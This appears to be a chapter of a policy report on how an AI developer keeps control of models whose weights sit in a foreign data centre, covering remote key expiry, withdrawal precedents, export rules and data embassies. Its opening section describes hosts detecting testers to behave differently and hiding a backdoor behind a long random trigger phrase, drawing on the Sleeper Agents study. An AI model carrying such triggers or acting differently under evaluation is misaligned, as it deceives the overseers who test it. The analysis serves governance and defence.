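The tests would miss an altered model that the ministry kept for itself. They would reach only the public service, which would pass, while officials used another copy in the same building, much as Unit 8200 had its own area of Azure. S could also recognise the testers and treat them differently. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. To avoid being recognised, P would have to make its accounts look local and vary its questions, and in some countries opening accounts under false names might be illegal.

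Even a shared copy of the model can contain a change that appears only when someone enters a password. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior. If the ministry's engineers used a long random phrase as the trigger instead of a year, P would almost certainly never guess it.

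Testing from abroad takes few resources and is still worth doing. It would show if S had removed a filter for everyone, or if a fine-tuned model was repeating the government's position to the public, since a change meant to influence the public has to appear in the public version.

### Training the model to refuse

If P can't rely on S's staff to refuse an order, it could try to make the model refuse. The best-known attempt is in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train the character and behaviour of its Claude models.

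The constitution ranks the parties whose instructions Claude should follow: Anthropic, then the businesses that build products on the model, then users. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, or is training it without Anthropic's authority, it should withdraw its help and become "safely passive". The same applies if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude should not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown.

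A related passage deals with illegitimate power. People who seized power in the past needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, to cooperate, and some refused. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse in the same way. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power is subject to real checks, and whether those using it act openly. eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* describes Claude as a "conscientious objector" that may turn down harmful requests even from Anthropic.

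These rules are hard to apply to the ministry's letter. S is a legitimate operator, nobody has stolen anything, and a court has signed the warrant. A secret order is less open than a public one, but most criminal investigations are secret for a while. Claude might reasonably help a court find a bomber and refuse to help a ministry find its critics, but the two requests could be worded almost identically.

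The model also relies mostly on what people tell it. The ministry can write system instructions that describe a routine fraud inquiry approved by Anthropic. A prankster can falsely claim that the secret police have seized the data centre, and a model that acted on such claims too readily would stop working for a hospital. Anthropic's requirement for strong evidence reduces these false alarms but also makes the refusal easier to avoid.

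The main objection is that whoever holds the weights can retrain the model. Its refusal to serve captors comes from training, like its other refusals, so training on a few more examples might remove it. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to resist retraining, even by captors. This is sensible because a model that would deceive its trainers to resist thieves might also deceive Anthropic if it misjudged the situation. The constitution also doesn't fully cover some of Anthropic's specialised models, and a host government that wants its own version may well get one of those.

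A model's refusal is more useful when the ministry has only a login than when it has the weights. S's staff can't retrain the model, because they can't read the weights and P controls fine-tuning. Officials would have to trick the model one request at a time, and P might notice. If the ministry had the weights, it would need someone able to fine-tune a model, and perhaps a few days, to retrain it. It would also have to tell that person what the model was refusing to do.

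## Withdrawal, remote shutdown and agreements between states

If the interior ministry insists on its order and P refuses, P can stop supplying the model and leave the country. This gives P some control only if something the ministry values stops working when P leaves. P's home state could also try to prevent the conflict by getting the host state to promise in advance not to issue such an order.

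### What P can switch off from home

P can withdraw accounts, keys, updates and licences without help from anyone at S.

Closing accounts works best when the model runs on P's own machines in its home state, because the service then ends within seconds and no one in the host state can restart it.

P can use the decryption key to keep some control over weights in S's data centre. Refusing to send the key again doesn't stop a machine that is already running, but P can make the key temporary. The software could request a new signed permission from P's server every 24 hours, for example, and erase the key from memory if none arrives. This works even if the ministry disconnects the network, because the software needs no signal to erase the key. If the ministry seized the site ten hours after the last renewal, the model would run for at most 14 more hours.

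P could shorten the permission to one hour, but then a damaged undersea cable could shut down the hospital's model too. The machine also needs a clock that S's engineers can't turn back. Someone with physical access may still be able to break the hardware that protects the key.

A remote lock can work on stolen farm machinery. In 2022 Russian troops took nearly $5 million worth of it from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya. CNN reported that the machines had been locked remotely, so they would not start when they arrived. Model weights, unlike a combine harvester, can be copied. If the ministry copies the decrypted weights before the permission runs out, it can run them on other machines that don't require permission from P.

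Stopping updates is much slower, because the installed model keeps running while its software ages. Ending a licence does not stop the model unless someone complies with the termination or enforces it.

### When a threat to leave is believable

The ministry will ignore the threat if it thinks P can't afford to carry it out. Arm relied too heavily on its Chinese revenue to cut off its venture there when the venture defied it. A developer that earns 1% of its revenue in a country is in a much stronger position, but leasing a gigawatt of chips there would weaken it.

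P also has to consider S's 40 employees. Most are probably citizens of the host state with homes and families there, so P can't just fly them out, and the police could stop those who want to leave. P can remove their logins before it announces anything, so that nobody can get the weights by threatening them. It can also offer to relocate the few people who worked directly with the ministry. These steps don't guarantee the safety of those who stay. X did get its staff out of reach in Brazil, but it still gave in within weeks.

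If P erases the weights before an order forbids it, the negotiation also ends, because P has nothing left to withdraw. P might therefore wait too long in the hope of a deal.

### Google ends censored search in China

Google opened a Chinese search site, Google.cn, in 2006 and left out results the government banned. In January 2010 it announced that hackers in China had attacked it and more than twenty other American companies. It had also found that outsiders were routinely reading the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights activists connected with China. Google said it would stop censoring its results.

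Google's talks with the Chinese government lasted two months. According to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), officials were clear throughout that self-censorship was "a non-negotiable legal requirement". On 22 March Google began redirecting Google.cn visitors to its Hong Kong site, where it offered uncensored results in the simplified Chinese characters that mainland readers use. It kept its research work and a sales team on the mainland.

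The announcement also tried to protect those employees. Google wrote that executives in the United States had made and carried out all the decisions, and that none of its staff in China "can, or should, be held responsible for them". China is not known to have punished any of those employees. P should be able to say the same truthfully, which is another reason why the people who can stop the model should work in P's home country.

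A Chinese official accused Google of breaking a "written promise" and called it "totally wrong", according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in PBS's *Google to stop censoring search results in China*. Google still needed a government licence for its mainland site, and officials objected to the site automatically redirecting users to the Hong Kong one. That summer Google replaced the redirection with a page linking to the Hong Kong site. In *Google and China*, the campaign group Human Rights First expressed concern that this would deprive average users of the Hong Kong service. The government renewed the licence in July.

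Google had regained control over its own conduct, but Chinese users gained little. The national firewall blocked many of their searches for banned subjects on the Hong Kong site, so the state took over the censoring that Google had done. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from about a third to about a fifth within a year, and its Chinese competitor Baidu gained most of what it lost. In 2014 China blocked most of Google's remaining services.

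Google could bear this because China provided only a small share of its revenue, which analysts put at a few hundred million dollars a year out of about $24 billion worldwide. It could also withdraw in a day, because it could serve the same users from Hong Kong and apparently left behind nothing that the government could run as a search engine on its own. A developer that serves China's neighbours from home could leave in the same way, but P could not, because its weights are in S's data centre.

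The decision was also not final. Google later began building a new censored search engine for China and dropped it only after The Intercept revealed the project in 2018 and employees protested.

### Microsoft, SAP and an Indian refinery

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries and about 6,600 filling stations. Russia's Rosneft owns 49.13% of the company. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft suspended its services to the company a few days later, on 22 July according to Security Today's *Welcome to the New World of Risk*.

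Microsoft, an American company, cut off Nayara, an Indian one, because of European sanctions, and no Indian court was involved. Employees lost their email, Teams and access to company data. According to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025), Nayara complained that it had paid for its licences in full and that Microsoft was acting "based solely on Microsoft's unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. The Indian government's position was that it does not subscribe to unilateral sanctions, according to S&P Global.

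Nayara sued Microsoft's Indian subsidiary in the Delhi High Court, using a law that lets judges grant urgent protection in disputes headed for arbitration. The judge issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. By the next hearing, on 30 July, Microsoft had restored the services, and the judge let Nayara withdraw its petition and return if the trouble recurred. This account is from Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*. The judge never ruled on whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services, though Nayara described the result as a decision in its favour.

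It is therefore unclear how much the court influenced Microsoft's restoration of services to Nayara Energy. Microsoft said only that it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). But the timing suggests that the lawsuit helped.

The cut-off disrupted Nayara but did not cripple it. The company switched to an Indian provider, Rediff, for email. Nayara did reduce output at the refinery, but Hydrocarbon Processing attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

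SAP had also stopped supporting Nayara that July, and this dispute lasted much longer. Nayara uses SAP's software to run its business. SAP withdrew maintenance, expert help and the keys that developers need to modify its code. Nayara had already installed the software, which was not a cloud service like Microsoft's email, so it stayed in place without SAP's support. Nayara said it could not make the updates needed for a change in India's sales tax, and it risked security flaws and breakdowns that nobody would repair.

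On 21 September 2026, after 14 months, the Delhi High Court ordered SAP India to resume full support for Nayara Energy immediately, as Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026) reported. SAP had argued that its German parent could face criminal liability under EU law. The judge replied that the Indian subsidiary was a separate company that could provide the service, and that the contract gave Indian law priority over foreign rules. He also stressed that Nayara supplies around 8% of India's energy needs. The order is interim, so SAP could still win at trial, but the judge declined to delay the order by a few weeks.

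A host court can therefore try to reverse P's shutdown by giving orders to S. If P's engineers at home switched off the model and S's staff could not restart it, the model would stay off, but S's managers would have to explain to a judge why they were not obeying. P could reserve the right in every contract to suspend the model for safety reasons. A court might well respect that right, but would be less likely to if the customer supplied 8% of the country's energy.

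### Refusing some customers in advance

A developer can avoid cutting off a customer later by refusing it at the outset. Anthropic had long kept its models out of China and certain other countries, but companies from those countries could still sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it began excluding any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries, wherever the customer operates.

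Anthropic's reason was close to the subject of the ministry's letter. It argued that companies controlled from authoritarian countries can be legally forced to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees prefer. It also worried that such companies could use its models to help train competing ones. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

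Refusing to enter a country is less disruptive than withdrawing later, because the company has no data centre there to evacuate and no hospital there depends on its model. Refusing also makes the company's later threats more believable, since it has shown that it will give up revenue to keep to its policy.

But ownership is a rough guide to who can be compelled. The rule excludes a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company, but may allow a company with 49% Chinese ownership even if Beijing has great influence over it. It also doesn't cover S, which is wholly owned by an American parent. S's managers have to obey the interior ministry, which is the same kind of legal compulsion that worried Anthropic about Chinese companies. If P applied this reasoning consistently, it would consider what each host state's law can force people to do, and would put the weights of its best models only in states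 where it could accept that risk.

### What a cut-off teaches the host

Every use of an off switch shows other governments that it exists. *Starlink and the digital sovereignty question* (Hindustan Times, 2026) sensibly suggests that a country should worry when an outsider can interrupt an essential service and the country cannot restore it before serious harm follows. Nayara's email hardly met this test, because a substitute was available within days, but its SAP software came closer.

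Microsoft tried to reassure Indian customers after the dispute. It promised public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure clearer notice if a foreign government's order forced a suspension, internal checks before any interruption, and legal action where appropriate to preserve access to their data. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Revamps Governance Model for India's Public Sector after Nayara Dispute* also describes a previously announced project to run Microsoft's AI services on the cloud of Yotta, an Indian company. Such arrangements reassure customers partly because they leave Microsoft with less control over the system.

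Lawfare recounts reports from May and June 2025 that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. The reports alarmed European officials. Microsoft denied suspending services to the court, but the dispute over what happened did little to calm people who feared an American kill switch.

A June 2026 directive made Anthropic switch off two models. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) argued that this strengthened a warning of "technological colonisation" from Vivek Raghavan of the Indian developer Sarvam AI. Sarvam would benefit if India bought fewer foreign models, but the warning could still be right.

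Hosts learn the same thing from a shutdown over safety as from one over sanctions, and a threat to leave becomes less effective each time a company carries it out. P should therefore use its remote shutdown rarely and explain why each time. Even then, some hosts will respond by demanding a local copy that P can't turn off, or by building a substitute, as Nexperia's Chinese unit did when its wafer shipments stopped.

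### American terms in the Emirates

An agreement with the host state could spare both the developer and that state a withdrawal or remote shutdown. The most developed examples involve the UAE, and the United States wanted them mainly to keep China from getting American technology.

When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, it received a minority stake and a board seat. Their assurance agreement has "Intergovernmental" in its name, and the US and UAE governments had a say in the negotiations, but it binds only the two companies. G42 agreed to check its customers' identities to exclude Chinese entities, and to protect Microsoft's technology from diversion. According to Chavez, Microsoft also considered a "vault-within-a-vault", which would isolate the chips and model weights from the rest of G42's building. Such a vault would be useful to P, but the public record does not show whether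 Microsoft built it.

The 5-gigawatt campus that contains Stargate UAE falls under a partnership that the American and UAE governments announced in May 2025. The UAE committed in broad terms to adopting security rules compatible with American ones. In October 2025 Chavez found no equivalent of the Microsoft–G42 agreement for the site, and the detailed conditions were still under negotiation. A preliminary deal reportedly allowed up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year into the country, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. Chavez expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and personnel, require logs that auditors could check, and give American officials a right to inspect. The approvals granted in November 2025 came with security and reporting conditions.

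The United States has also asked host governments directly for promises. Under a 2024 scheme for approving foreign data centres in advance, the host country must assure the US government that the technology will be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). But the Emirati government, for example, could honestly give that assurance and still order OpenAI to loosen a filter.

### The November 2026 chip rule

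On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres, a risk the United States had previously relied on individual deals to address.

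The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

This is far below the hundreds of thousands of chips planned for Abu Dhabi. The rule also applies to later changes of use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that someone may need a licence to transfer chips within a country for this purpose, even if they had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

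The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American P could therefore keep supplying S in Brazil.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a unilateral rule, lists possible consequences for host countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a less favorable status under American export controls.

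The same document formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights. American law now regulates who rents 760 chips in Malaysia but has no special export category for the model that runs on them. Under the new rule, P's home state could punish the host if the interior ministry took over S and rented its chips to a Chinese company, but not if the ministry used the chips to unmask anonymous authors.

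### Data embassies

Estonia's 2017 agreement with Luxembourg is the clearest example of an agreement that restrains a host state from interfering with someone else's machines. It lets Estonia keep servers in a data centre in Luxembourg, known as a data embassy. Estonia had suffered large cyberattacks in 2007 and also has to consider that Russia might invade, so it wanted copies of essential records, such as the land register, in a place where its government could keep using them.

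Ordinary diplomatic law protects embassy buildings and archives, but it was doubtful whether this covered a room of servers with no diplomats in it. Estonia and Luxembourg therefore wrote the protection into their agreement. Luxembourg treats the premises as inviolable, so its officials need Estonia's consent to enter, and the servers are immune from search and seizure. If S's data centre had this status, the interior ministry's technicians could not lawfully enter it.

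Only states can make an agreement like the one between Estonia and Luxembourg, so P's home government would have to sign it and take some responsibility for the site. This would protect P from the host government but make P more dependent on its home government. Estonia also stores its own records and serves its own citizens, so Luxembourg has little reason to care what is stored there. A host state would care a great deal about a commercial model that its hospitals and ministries use every day.

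Saudi Arabia has proposed to sell something similar. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of protected data centre:

- A private hub would serve only a foreign government, under an agreement between that government and Saudi Arabia.
- An extended hub would be run by a company but come under the law of a foreign state that has an agreement with the kingdom.
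- A virtual hub would be an ordinary provider's data centre in which customers' content comes under the law of a chosen foreign country, and Saudi courts would help to enforce that country's orders.

The extended hub is the most relevant to P, because the home state's law, rather than the host's, would apply to the company's data centre. An order under Saudi law to hand over the weights might then have no legal force there. The draft covers data and jurisdiction, but not who may change a model's safeguards. The kingdom would also find it easier to leave a hub alone if it mostly served customers abroad than if it answered questions from Saudi citizens.

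The arrangements differ in who would notice a breach and what would happen next:

| Arrangement | What it covers | Who is bound | Who checks | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 assurances | Security, diversion to China, use of Microsoft's technology | The two companies | A joint committee, meant to meet quarterly | Financial penalties, with arbitration in London |
| US–UAE campus terms | Chips and site security | Both governments, and companies through chip approvals | American inspectors, if the final terms match expectations | Probably the loss of further chips |
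| November 2026 rule | Chips and who rents them | Suppliers and data centres | Suppliers and data centres, by checking their customers | Export penalties for companies, trade measures against states |
| Estonia's data embassy | Government data and servers | Estonia and Luxembourg | Estonia controls entry | A dispute between the two governments |
| Saudi draft law | Data centres and their content | Saudi Arabia and partner states or companies | Left largely to later agreements | Left largely to later agreements |

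None of these agreements clearly forbids a host government from ordering a change in a model's behaviour. A host could conceivably promise not to do so, since CSIS thought that American export conditions could secure commitments to responsible use of AI as well as better security.

### Would the host keep its promise in a crisis?

A government has good reason to keep its word if it will need something from the other side later. The UAE wants American chips and has already given up equipment to get them. G42 told CSIS that it had scrapped Chinese equipment worth $1.7–2 billion, though much of it had already lost value. Microsoft staff saw some of it being removed.

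The same episode also gives reasons for doubt. G42 sold its investments in Chinese companies, but Bloomberg reported that they went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund overseen by the same national security adviser. A government may keep the part of a promise that visitors can see and be less strict about the rest. Inspectors looking for missing chips or Chinese customers could easily see racks of Huawei equipment, but they would have no reason to open a filter's settings and check whether it exempts one ministry's account.

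The threatened punishment would also take effect slowly. A host that lost access to new chips could keep using its old ones for years, so the threat may not deter a ministry that needs to find a bomber this week. P's home state would have to decide whether to punish a government it may need for military bases, investment or help against China. It might not want to use its influence to defend P's safety policy, especially if it dislikes the policy.

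States usually keep even inconvenient promises. They rarely break into embassies, for example, largely because they have embassies of their own. But in April 2024 Ecuadorian police stormed the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice president who had taken refuge there. Mexico broke off diplomatic relations and sued in the International Court of Justice, but Ecuador kept him in custody. If a government broke an agreement by copying a model's weights, no court judgment could get the copy back.

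The host might be more likely to honour a more modest promise in a crisis. It could keep its right to give orders to S, as a company on its own soil, but agree that any order about weights or safeguards would go to P openly and take effect only after 72 hours. P could use that time to contest the order, clear up a misunderstanding, or erase the weights and leave. If police turned up without notice, P would know at once that the host had broken its promise.

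The host should get the same protection in return. P's home state could promise 72 hours' notice before ordering P to cut off the hospital, far more notice than Anthropic got in June 2026. Both governments would want an exception for emergencies, and either could abuse it. Seventy-two hours is more than enough time to copy a terabyte of weights, so the locks on the machines would still have to hold until P had erased the weights.
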